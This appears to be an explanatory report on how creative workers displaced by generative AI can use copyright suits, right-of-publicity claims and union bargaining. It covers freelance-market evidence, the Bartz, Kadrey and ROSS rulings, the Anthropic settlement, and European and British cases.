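# Legal channels for creative workers displaced by AI, and their effect on the pace of AI deployment

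## Who loses creative work to AI, and which legal tools are open to them

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, speech, music and video from short instructions. Since 2022, when image generators such as Midjourney and the chatbot ChatGPT reached the public, clients and employers have used such systems for some of the work they used to pay copywriters, illustrators, translators, voice actors and other creative workers to do. The resulting loss of paid work or hours, or lower rates, is usually called displacement.

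Some creative workers sue the companies that copied their work or voice. Three illustrators brought one of the earliest such cases in January 2023, against the companies behind several image generators. Others bargain through unions, as American screenwriters and actors did when they went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. In some countries and trades, unions and employers set terms for a whole industry. It is unclear whether any of this changes deployment pace, meaning how fast companies release AI systems and put them to use in production, as distinct from how fast the systems improve.

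### How much work has gone

Economists first studied freelance platforms, where clients can stop buying at short notice, in the months around ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in occupations more exposed to generative AI got 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less, according to their summary of the 2024 study in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. Another team studied 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023 and found that postings for easily automated work fell by 21 percent relative to manual work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Copywriting postings fell by more than 30 percent, The Decoder reported, and graphic design and 3D modelling postings fell by 17 percent after the image generators arrived.

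Freelance writing has continued to decline in newer data. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with job postings on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, postings for content writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, fell at more than twice the rate of postings overall. Over the following year, the category shrank again, from about 1.8 to about 1.3 percent of all postings. Art and illustration slipped slightly, to 1.1 percent, while video and animation grew to almost 10 percent. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject, and they present their results as descriptive, not causal. In 20 of the 63 categories they matched, demand did not follow the simple pattern of fewer postings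 where ChatGPT use is heavy.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, to follow firms that were buying on freelance marketplaces in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of those firms' spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. *What the jobs report won't show* (Moretti, 2026) reported that the share was 0.10 percent by early 2026, and that 58.5 percent of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely. The figures include programmers and consultants as well as creative workers, and they probably overstate AI's effect. Some firms that were buying in 2022 would have stopped anyway. Spending by the heaviest buyers was already unusually high in late 2021, so part of the fall may predate AI, as Stevens acknowledges. Stevens also dates ChatGPT's launch to October 2022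 and counts the whole third quarter of that year as "after", although only OpenAI's testers had the product then.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) is the most careful study of illustration. It covers Pixiv, the largest sharing site for anime- and manga-style art. NovelAI's image generator, which was good at that style, launched in October 2022. A month later, about 22 percent of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, against 4 percent of comics, because the tool could not keep a character consistent from panel to panel. The study therefore used comic artists as a comparison group. Illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1 percent relative to the comic artists, and those who linked to commercial sites cut theirs by 14.3 percent. Viewers also bookmarked illustrations less. The drop was steeper among artists who drew the franchises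 that had received a flood of AI images, which makes direct competition a likelier cause than general discouragement about AI. The study has no data on sales or income.

The evidence on income comes from surveys, and people who have lost work have more reason to answer them. The Association of Photographers, a trade body with mostly British and European members, got replies from about 600 of its 3,000 members in 2026. Of these, 58 percent had lost commissions to generative AI, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026). Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a joint report by five British creators' groups that used evidence from more than 10,000 people. Nearly a third of illustrators and more than half of authors reported lost work, according to The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their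 careers*. The joint report also gives 58 percent for photographers, which is probably the association's figure rather than a separate finding.

Japanese surveys found lower rates of income loss, and one also measured gains, which is rare. The newspaper Nikkei surveyed about 300 visual creators in spring 2026 and found that 22 percent had lost income to AI in the past year, 9 percent had gained and 49 percent saw no change, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. Asked why income had fallen, 40 percent said clients had replaced orders with AI. A survey with 24,991 responses found that about one in ten had lost income, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*.

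Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010, and found lower translator employment where people used it more. Today much of the loss is worse work at lower rates, as clients send out machine output for correction, known as post-editing, instead of ordering a translation. Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025 for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026). Most respondents had noticed the shift to post-editing, and 29.4 percent of the 197 who answered the question were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. Results were more even in Belgium, where just over a third of 114 translators saw turnover fall in 2024 and just under a third saw it rise, according to The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (2025).

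The only evidence on voice work comes from surveys. In early 2026, 21 percent of voice actors surveyed by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) said they had knowingly lost jobs to synthetic voices, up six points from a year earlier. NAVA's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026) reports this figure, though its headline seems to use the previous year's number. NAVA recruited its 1,379 respondents through social media and its own contact list, according to *The State of Voiceover* (2026), so the year-on-year rise is more informative than the level. Actors also can't report losses they don't know about, such as auditions that were never held.

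Present evidence of lost work is weakest in music. *Dream machine* (2026) cites the streaming service Deezer's April 2026 report that AI-generated tracks made up 44 percent of new uploads, or about 75,000 tracks a day. Upload counts measure how much music is available, not what people listen to or pay for. Nearly three-quarters of British musicians fear for their living, but nobody has yet measured lost sessions or commissions well.

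But a careful study by Christos Makridis, an economist at Arizona State University, found no clear fall in earnings in American artistic occupations where a language model could plausibly do more of the tasks, and mixed results on employment. Makridis summarised the work in the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*. Production jobs in Los Angeles fell by more than 35 percent between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Duke University, but this is weaker evidence of AI's effect because the period also includes two long strikes and cuts to streaming budgets.

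These findings are consistent with each other if clients cut outside purchases before they cut staff. Makridis's payroll data would then not include the losses that appear in Upwork's and Ramp's records. If so, freelancers in routine writing and stand-alone illustration lose work first, and they have no employer to bargain with.

### Displacement, taking and underpayment

Suppose a publisher used to pay an illustrator $800 for a book cover. If the publisher now generates its covers with AI, the illustrator loses that work, which is displacement. If an AI company copied the illustrator's portfolio to train its system, that is a taking, even if the publisher keeps hiring the illustrator. If the illustrator uploaded pictures to a stock library whose terms allow AI training and now gets a small bonus for it, that is a permitted use at a poor price. Adobe trained its Firefly image generator largely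 on its own stock library in this way, and set the contributors' bonus itself.

People can suffer any of these harms without the others. Among 258 British novelists, 59 percent said AI companies had used their work without permission and 39 percent said their income had already suffered, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. At least a fifth of the sample therefore reported a taking but no loss of income. Taking also does harm by itself. According to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, photographers on the image site Unsplash whose pictures went into an AI training set uploaded around 40 percent fewer new images than comparable users, and the decline began before the public could use the main image generators. Conversely, a Quebec translator can lose a client to a system trained on government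 documents she never worked on.

Creative workers can more easily sue over the taking of their work or underpayment than over lost customers, because in the first two cases they have a right and someone owes them a duty. A copyright owner can identify the work, the copy and the company that made the copy. A contributor with a bad licence has a contract that a court can enforce and the parties can renegotiate. But nobody has a right to a customer, so a publisher can stop buying covers unless it promised to keep buying them, and courts treat the loss of business to a cheaper rival as ordinary competition. American employers with 100 or more staff must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but the rule does not prevent the layoff or cover freelancers.

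The lawsuits target AI companies, but most of a lost fee appears to stay with the client. Stevens estimated that for every dollar the most exposed firms cut from their spending on freelance marketplaces, they spent about three cents more on AI providers. In a less exposed group, the increase was 30 cents. The estimate is rough and leaves out the cost of running AI in-house.

Copyright law has one theory, market dilution, under which displacement can count in court. It holds that AI output harms a work's market by flooding it with competing material, even if no single output copies anything. The book trade may be an example. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the number of books in one sample grew 38-fold from January 2023 to March 2026 while quarterly sales grew only 7-fold, and revenue per book fell in most genres. But courts consider dilution only as part of the fair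 use defence, after the plaintiff has shown that the defendant copied a work the plaintiff owns, so the theory gives no claim to writers whose books were not copied.

### The three tools

A misappropriation claim is a lawsuit alleging that someone took a person's work, voice or likeness without permission. Copyright protects works. In the United States, the right of publicity, which is mostly state law, protects a person's name, voice and appearance from commercial use. The plaintiff must prove ownership of the right, show what the defendant copied or used, and overcome any defences. If the plaintiff wins, the court can award money and may order the defendant to stop that use. A worker can file without an employer, union or colleague. The claim concerns a use that has already happened, and the case can take years.

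A union can negotiate limits on AI in a collective agreement, a contract with one or more employers that sets terms for all the workers it covers. The parties may agree on nearly anything lawful, such as notice before a studio uses AI, consent for a digital replica (an AI-made copy of a real performer's voice or appearance), a payment, or a minimum number of staff. They can therefore bargain over displacement even though it is not a legal wrong. If the employer breaks a term, the union usually takes the dispute to grievance arbitration, where a private neutral arbitrator decides it. Most agreements run for a few years and then come up for renewal, when either side can trade the AI terms away.

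Sectoral bargaining sets terms across an industry or occupation, so a firm that agrees to keep human illustrators need not fear competition from a rival that did not agree. An employers' association can sign for its members, as the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) does for the major American studios and streamers. In some countries the government can also extend the agreement, making it binding on employers who never signed. The US government has no general power to do this, and American freelancers who set prices together risk breaking antitrust law.

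### Choosing between them

Most cases are decided by who owns the copyright. In the United States, whatever an employee creates within the scope of the job is a work made for hire, which means the employer owns the copyright and is legally the author. A commissioned piece is a work made for hire only if both sides sign a document saying so and the piece belongs to one of nine kinds listed in the Copyright Act, including translations, contributions to magazines, parts of films and illustrations that accompany someone else's text. A poster or company logo usually falls outside the list, so a client who wants the copyright needs a signed transfer. A creator who transferred a copyright in return for royalties can generally still sue over it, but the creator of a work made for hire generally cannot. British law is similar for staff work, and a British freelancer keeps the copyright unless she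 signs it over.

The timing of registration affects how much a claim is worth. The owner of an American work must register it with the US Copyright Office before suing. Owners who registered before the copying began, or within three months of publication, can also seek legal fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. Statutory damages are normally $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. An illustrator who registers only after learning that her pictures were in a training set has to prove actual loss instead, and the loss from one drawing among millions may be very small.

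American labour law gives employees, but not independent contractors, the right to make an employer bargain with their union. Creative workers tend to have either this right or the copyright in their work, but not both. American screenwriters work mostly as studio employees, project by project. The studio owns the script, and the Writers Guild of America (WGA) can bargain over it. Novelists own their books but have no employer to bargain with.

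Collective agreements cover workers based on the job, not on union membership. A performer who isn't a member still gets the contract's terms on a production that has signed it, but a member who takes an unsigned job gets nothing from it.

The right legal tool depends on the worker's goal. Lawsuits mostly produce money for past copying. Consent in advance usually comes from a contract, though copyright and publicity owners can refuse a licence and sue anyone who goes ahead. A duty to give notice or bargain is a more dependable way to delay deployment than a lawsuit, since a disputed system normally stays on sale unless a judge orders otherwise. A ban requires an employer's signed agreement or a new statute. Courts seldom deliver what many workers want. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 89.9 percent of the photographers in the 2026 association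 survey had no interest in licensing their pictures for training, and a damages award is much like a late licence fee.

When a studio trains a model on its own archive and then halves its animation team, a staff animator has no copyright claim over the training, because the drawings are works made for hire and belong to the studio. If an outside AI company copies the finished film, that claim belongs to the studio too. When Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over their characters in 2025, the animators who drew them had no part in the claim. The right of publicity does not help either, since a drawing style is neither a voice nor a face. The remaining option is a union. If the studio has signed with the Animation Guild, which represents many animators in Los Angeles, the animator can ask the guild to enforce any AI terms it won. Otherwise the animator and colleagues can organise, and labour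 law protects them while they do, but a contract may come after the layoffs. Only drawings the animator made independently, outside the job, could support a personal lawsuit.

A freelance illustrator with registered copyrights is in nearly the opposite position. Suppose the illustrator has lost ten commissions at $800 each, and an AI company copied three drawings registered in good time. No one owes the illustrator the lost $8,000. If the company's fair use defence fails, a court can award between $2,250 and $90,000 for the three drawings, or more if the copying was wilful. An illustrator who had lost no work could collect as much. The first practical step is to check old client contracts, in case one of them transferred the copyright or licensed the images for training. The illustrator has no union contract and, in the United States, little room to bargain jointly over fees.

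A day player is an actor hired by the day for a small speaking part. The producer owns the film, and a federal appeals court held in *Garcia v. Google* (2015) that an actress had no separate copyright in her few seconds on screen. On a production covered by SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, a day player has a contract instead. The union's 2023 agreement with the AMPTP required consent and payment for digital replicas, so a studio that reuses her face without asking faces a grievance. If an advertiser unconnected to the film clones her voice, she can sue under the right of publicity in states that recognise it. Her consent is not needed if the studio fills the part with a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character who resembles nobody in particular. In that case, the 2023 agreement required notice to the union and a chance to bargain, which is more than a non-union animator or an illustrator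 would get.

For workers in the United States the tools line up as follows.

| Worker | Misappropriation claim | AI terms in a union contract | Sectoral bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff employee, no union | Closed for work done on the job; open for own voice, likeness and private work | Closed until colleagues organise and win a contract | Closed |
| Staff employee under a union contract | Closed for work done on the job; open for own voice, likeness and private work | Open, through the union | Open where the employer bargains through an association |
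| Performer or screenwriter on a union project | Mostly closed for the film or script; open if an outsider copies voice or likeness | Open for that project | Open in practice for studios that bargain through the AMPTP |
| Freelancer with copyrights registered in time | Open, with statutory damages | Closed | Mostly closed by antitrust law |
| Freelancer with unregistered copyrights | Open after registration, usually for actual loss only | Closed | Mostly closed by antitrust law |
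| Freelancer who did work made for hire | Closed for that work | Closed, unless a union contract covers the job | Mostly closed by antitrust law |
| Voice actor on a non-union job | Open for a cloned voice in some states, unless a signed release allows it | Closed | Mostly closed for independent contractors |

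## Suing over the use of creative work as training data

A freelancer who kept her copyrights and registered them in time is better placed than most creative workers to sue over training. She must show that she owns a registered work and that the AI company copied it, then defeat the company's fair use defence, which in American law allows some copying without a licence. She doesn't have to prove that she lost a customer, though evidence of lost sales can help her against that defence. One book or drawing is seldom worth the cost of a federal lawsuit, so she will usually also need a judge to certify a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If she wins, the court can award money, issue an order against the company, or both.

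### Ownership, registration and proof of copying

Before suing, creators need to check whether they still own the copyright under their old contracts and whether the work is registered. Owners of foreign works can sue without registering, but they too need timely registration to collect statutory damages. In 2025 an ordinary online registration cost $45 to $65, and a photographer could register up to 750 pictures with one $55 application.

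Copyright owners have three years to sue, and most appeals courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. *The Atlantic* published searchable indexes of two pirated book collections used in AI training, Books3 in 2023 and Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2025. AI companies can argue that the three years began for the listed authors when each index was published.

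Plaintiffs look for the training dataset because a finished model does not come with a list of the works it was trained on. The three illustrators who sued the image-generator companies in 2023 relied on LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. The writers who sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, got the company's own download records through discovery, when each side must hand over documents.

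Judges sometimes have to compare texts line by line. ROSS Intelligence, a legal start-up, trained its search engine on memos that a contractor had written with the help of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries that Westlaw's editors attach to court opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how the trial judge compared the questions in the memos with the headnotes and the opinions behind them. For 2,243 of 2,830 headnotes, the trial judge found the question so close to the headnote, and so far from the opinion, that no reasonable juror could have doubted the copying.

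The one other route for owners who never registered is Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which forbids removing an author's name or copyright notice to hide infringement. A court can award $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Results so far are mixed. In 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed the news site Raw Story's claim against OpenAI because the site had not shown a concrete injury. Another judge in the same court let a similar claim by The Intercept go ahead.

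### Fair use in three rulings

Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors together. The first is the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different aim. The second is the nature of the copied work, since a novel gets more protection than a list of facts. The third is how much of the work the defendant took, and the fourth is the effect of the use on the work's potential market or value.

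The Supreme Court tightened the purpose test for fair use in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. The Warhol foundation had licensed one of them, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, to a magazine. The Court held that the licensed picture served much the same purpose as the photograph, so its new style was not enough for the foundation to win on that test. AI companies therefore try to show that a chatbot has a different purpose from a book, and rights holders try to show that the two compete.

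The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, mostly from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror. It had also bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, then cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books.

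In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that training was highly transformative and a fair use. He ruled that scanning was also fair use, because Anthropic replaced each paper copy it had bought with a digital one and did not distribute the digital copies. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies, even if it later used some of them for training.

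Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had also trained its Llama models on pirated books. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he thought that market harm mattered more and that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. The authors lost because they had almost no evidence of harm. Meta's expert found that the release of a Llama model had not affected sales of their books, and even prompts designed to extract text produced no more than about 50 words from any of the books.

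The judges disagreed about how to assess the downloading of pirated copies. Alsup treated the download as a separate act that needed its own justification. Chhabria judged it by its eventual purpose, so downloading for transformative training could also be fair use.

In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, by contrast, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters in the trial court in February 2025. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* (2025) calls this the first such American decision on training data. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed it on 29 September 2026. The table gives Bibas's view of each of the four factors, since the appeals court may not have agreed with him on all of them.

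| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey* | *ROSS*, trial court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For Anthropic | For the authors | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | For the authors | For the authors | For the authors | For ROSS |
| Amount taken | For Anthropic | For the authors | For Meta | For ROSS |
| Market harm | For Anthropic | For the authors | For Meta, for lack of evidence | For Thomson Reuters |
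| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

In all four columns, the side that won on purpose and market harm won the case. The nature of the work did not determine the outcome. That factor favored the novelists, who lost on training, and went against Thomson Reuters, which won overall.

### Why *ROSS* may be a poor guide to chatbots

ROSS's product was a search engine that took a lawyer's plain-language question and returned passages from existing court opinions. It generated no new text, and Montgomery-Reeves notes that it was not generative AI. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS also sought Westlaw's customers, running advertisements that compared the two services and charging similar prices, and it won over some law firms.

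ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to users. The court called training an intermediate step towards a competing service and found the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). This reasoning is weaker against a chatbot. Alsup and Chhabria found training transformative largely because a language model can write new text for many purposes, which ROSS's system could not do. A chatbot is also not a direct replacement for any one novel the way ROSS was for Westlaw.

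Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Thomson Reuters's headnotes were less creative than most books. In that respect, a novelist or illustrator has a stronger claim than Thomson Reuters had.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect an early test of its reasoning in the pending cases. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, argues against the AI companies' view in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). On the other side, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court on fair use and on merger,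 the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

The decision binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, while the main chatbot cases are in New York and California. Its reasoning would also fit some creative trades better than others. A company that trains on a library of background music and then sells background music to the same advertisers is much more like ROSS than the maker of a general chatbot that can write a detective story among many other things.

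The case also shows how slow this route is. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and six years later it had won only on liability, with questions such as whether some copyrights had expired still unsettled. Few freelancers could pay for a case that long.

### Market dilution

Most displaced workers do not face a rival like ROSS, built from their own work to serve their own customers. Market dilution, the harm done by a large volume of competing material, fits their situation better. Chhabria set out the theory in *Kadrey*, and the US Copyright Office supported it in a May 2025 report. The theory depends on several premises, each of which can be disputed.

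The fair use statute directs judges to consider the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value. Chhabria reads this to cover any harm that flows from the copying, including sales lost to new works that don't copy the original. Alsup rejected this reading in *Bartz*. He compared the plaintiffs' argument to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books, and said that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria replied that teaching schoolchildren is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or skill.

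The next premise is that the copying caused the flood. An AI company can answer that its system would write just as well without any single plaintiff's book. But judges deciding fair use also consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1994. That shifts the question to how well AI systems would write without any unlicensed books, and they might write much worse.

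AI output must also replace the plaintiff's kind of work. Chhabria thought readers of a famous author were unlikely to switch to machine-written books, but that typical romance or spy novels might lose sales and new writers might never find an audience. The theory therefore most helps people who make routine or little-known work. Studies of freelancers also found the steepest losses in routine work.

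Finally, the harm must be large enough to outweigh a transformative purpose. Chhabria thought it often would be. But the authors had barely raised dilution, so this part of his opinion did not decide the case and binds no other judge. The Copyright Office's pre-publication report is not binding either, and the Office admitted that the theory was new ground for the courts. The Trump administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out.

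Evidence of dilution has improved since the plaintiffs lost in *Kadrey*, but it still has gaps. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy found that revenue per book fell, but this average would fall even if older books sold as well as before, because most of the new titles sell very little. A plaintiff needs to show that sales of existing, human-written books fell because of the new ones.

The study of the art site Pixiv has a better design for this because it had a comparison group, but it measured uploads, not income. Many of the artists drew other companies' characters, which weakens the artists' own copyright. A strong dilution case would combine a comparison group with sales records. Publishers and online shops hold most of those records, so plaintiffs would probably have to get them through discovery.

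### The OpenAI litigation in New York

A consolidated case against OpenAI and its investor Microsoft will probably produce the next important ruling. Authors and news publishers began suing the companies in 2023, in New York and California. Banner Witcoff's *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss* describes how the cases were combined before Judge Sidney Stein in New York.

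In September 2026 the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on issues whose important facts are undisputed. OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations filed on 4 September. The authors filed Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) the next day.

The two sides count different things. OpenAI found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers say that the companies took 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). In the authors' case, OpenAI says that at most 0.00007 percent of conversations, or seven in ten million, reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026). If Stein follows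 Alsup, these figures will help OpenAI a great deal, because they suggest that ChatGPT rarely gives readers a substitute copy. They do not bear on a dilution argument, which depends on new text, or on the complaint that OpenAI copied the articles in the first place.

Judges also disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm to the copyright owner. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count the fee that an AI company might have paid for training, because any fair use deprives the owner of a fee if the owner is assumed to be entitled to one. Bibas did count a potential market for training data in *ROSS*. At the appeal hearing, Thomson Reuters pointed out that ROSS had paid a third party for material after failing to get a licence (Sterne Kessler, *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*).

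In a brief to Stein after the Third Circuit's ruling, the Copyright Alliance argued that a real licensing market now exists, listing deals such as Amazon's with *The New York Times* and Universal Music's with Stability AI. Each new deal strengthens the argument, but most of those listed were made by large companies with catalogues to sell. A freelancer who has never had an offer for her work would find it harder to prove that she lost a deal.

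The final written arguments were due on 6 November, and as of March the court had not set a hearing date, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). Whoever loses is likely to appeal. The illustrators' case, filed in January 2023, was also awaiting its main rulings. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) listed it among the cases in which the firm expected decisive motions during 2026.

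### What the *Bartz* settlement paid

The *Kadrey* ruling covered only the thirteen authors who sued, so other writers could still sue Meta. *Bartz* became a class action. To certify a class, a judge must find that the members' claims have enough in common to be tried together. That is hard to show for training claims, because the fair use analysis may differ from book to book. It was easier for the piracy claims, because Anthropic had downloaded the two pirated collections in bulk and kept them.

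In July 2025 Alsup certified a class of people who owned the reproduction right in books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror, provided each book had a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration. He refused to certify a class for Books3 because its records were too poor to identify the books and their owners reliably. Anthropic then faced a trial in December 2025 over the pirated library alone. Within weeks of the certification, it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, covering 482,460 books.

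Statutory damages explain why the parties settled and for how much. The table applies the legal range to every book on the list.

| Amount per book | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $0.36 billion |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful copying | $72.4 billion |

The settlement came to about four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages per book and 2 percent of the maximum. Anthropic could not know how much a jury would award within that range, and even a modest award per book would have totaled several billion dollars. The authors risked losing the class certification or the piracy finding on appeal. Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed Alsup's ruling that training was fair use.

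An author receives less than $3,109 per book because legal fees come out of the fund first. Federal judges in the western states usually start from a fee of 25 percent of the fund, and the authors' lawyers asked for 20 percent, or $300 million, in December 2025. A 20 percent fee would leave about $2,487 per book, before smaller deductions for expenses and administration. A 25 percent fee would leave $2,332, and a 12.5 percent fee would leave $2,720.

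The remainder goes to whoever owns the rights. For trade and university press books, the default is an even split between author and publisher, so at a 20 percent fee the author would get about $1,244. Two co-authors would get $622 each. A self-published author, or one who had regained the rights, could keep all $2,487. Educational books have no default split, and the claimants must propose one.

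The $1,244 payment is not based on displacement. It is roughly the fee for one and a half of the $800 book covers in the earlier example, and it is paid once, for past copying, while lost commissions recur every year.

Payment took more than two years from the first complaint. The deadline for claims was 30 March 2026, and the court gave final approval on 20 July, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. If an author and a publisher disagree about the split, the administrator holds the money until they resolve the dispute. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) reports that a court order of 15 September set a 15 November deadline for the first payments, which were for books with no such dispute.

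The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence. It did not require the company to withdraw, retrain or change any model, to publish its training data, or to ask authors for permission in future. It also did not license future training. The authors gave up claims over past copying of the listed books, but kept any claims over what Claude produces.

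Under Alsup's ruling, AI companies can also avoid another such bill cheaply by buying the books. An author might earn three or four dollars in royalties from a new hardback that Anthropic scanned, and nothing from a second-hand copy.

The owners of most of the copied material got nothing. The 482,460 books on the list amount to less than 7 percent of the seven million files Anthropic downloaded. Some of the rest were duplicates, but the list also left out books that nobody had registered in time, which particularly affected self-published writers and authors published only outside the United States. Anyone whose work appeared only in Books3 got nothing. Journalists, songwriters and illustrators whose work Anthropic had copied from elsewhere also got nothing, as did ghostwriters and translators who had worked for hire.

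Some authors opted out of the settlement. The journalist John Carreyrou and several other writers sued Anthropic and five other AI companies in December 2025, complaining that $3,000 per book was only 2 percent of the legal maximum. They can seek much more per book, but they have to fight the fair use defence themselves and may lose.

### Rulings in Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union law has no general fair use defence. Instead, a 2019 directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved that right. For work published online, the reservation must be machine-readable. A separate exception for scientific research has no opt-out. Owners who win in European courts usually get a reasonable licence fee rather than American-style statutory damages, but they can often get a court order to stop the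 infringement.

The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested the exception by suing LAION, a German non-profit organisation that had copied one of his pictures while building its dataset. His stock agency's website had a notice, written in ordinary language, that prohibited automated copying. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024, and an appeals court upheld the result in December 2025, partly because it did not accept that machines could read such a notice when LAION made the copy in 2021. Creative workers in Europe therefore have reason to check how their agency, publisher or portfolio site words its opt-out, and whether the opt-out is also in code.

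GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had more success. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, and that storing them there was copying that the data-mining exception did not cover. It ordered OpenAI to stop and found it liable for damages, although OpenAI could still appeal. The songwriters did not have to pay for separate lawsuits because GEMA already managed their rights. The court's reasoning depends on memorised text, though, so it is less useful to writers whose work the model cannot reproduce.

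A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken nearly the opposite view of what a model is. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim over training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Getty still argued that bringing the finished model into the country was like importing an illegal copy. The judge disagreed because the model did not store Getty's photographs. She gave Getty permission to appeal that ruling. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over imitations of its watermark in early versions of Stable Diffusion.

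The disagreement matters for workers because AI companies can choose where they train their models. If a model contains copies of the works it was trained on, a copyright owner can sue wherever the company offers it. Otherwise, a British illustrator has little remedy at home for training done in the United States, and would have to sue in American courts, where the company could argue fair use.

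## Suing over copied voices, likenesses and imitative output

Some creative workers sue over what an AI system produces instead of what its maker copied to train it. Evidence for these claims is easier to find, because anyone with a subscription can generate a voice or picture and compare it with the original. A recognisable person can use the right of publicity, and the owner of a particular drawing, recording or character can use copyright, but neither protects a style of drawing, singing or reading aloud.

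### Voices, likenesses and styles

New York's right of publicity is in sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law. In *Opinion and Order*, a ruling in two voice actors' case against the AI company Lovo, Judge Oetken (2025) writes that a plaintiff must show that the defendant used her name, picture or voice within New York, for advertising or trade, without her written consent. She does not have to be famous, own the recording or register anything. But she must sue within one year of the first publication, even if she learns of it later, and the law does not cover news or matters of public interest.

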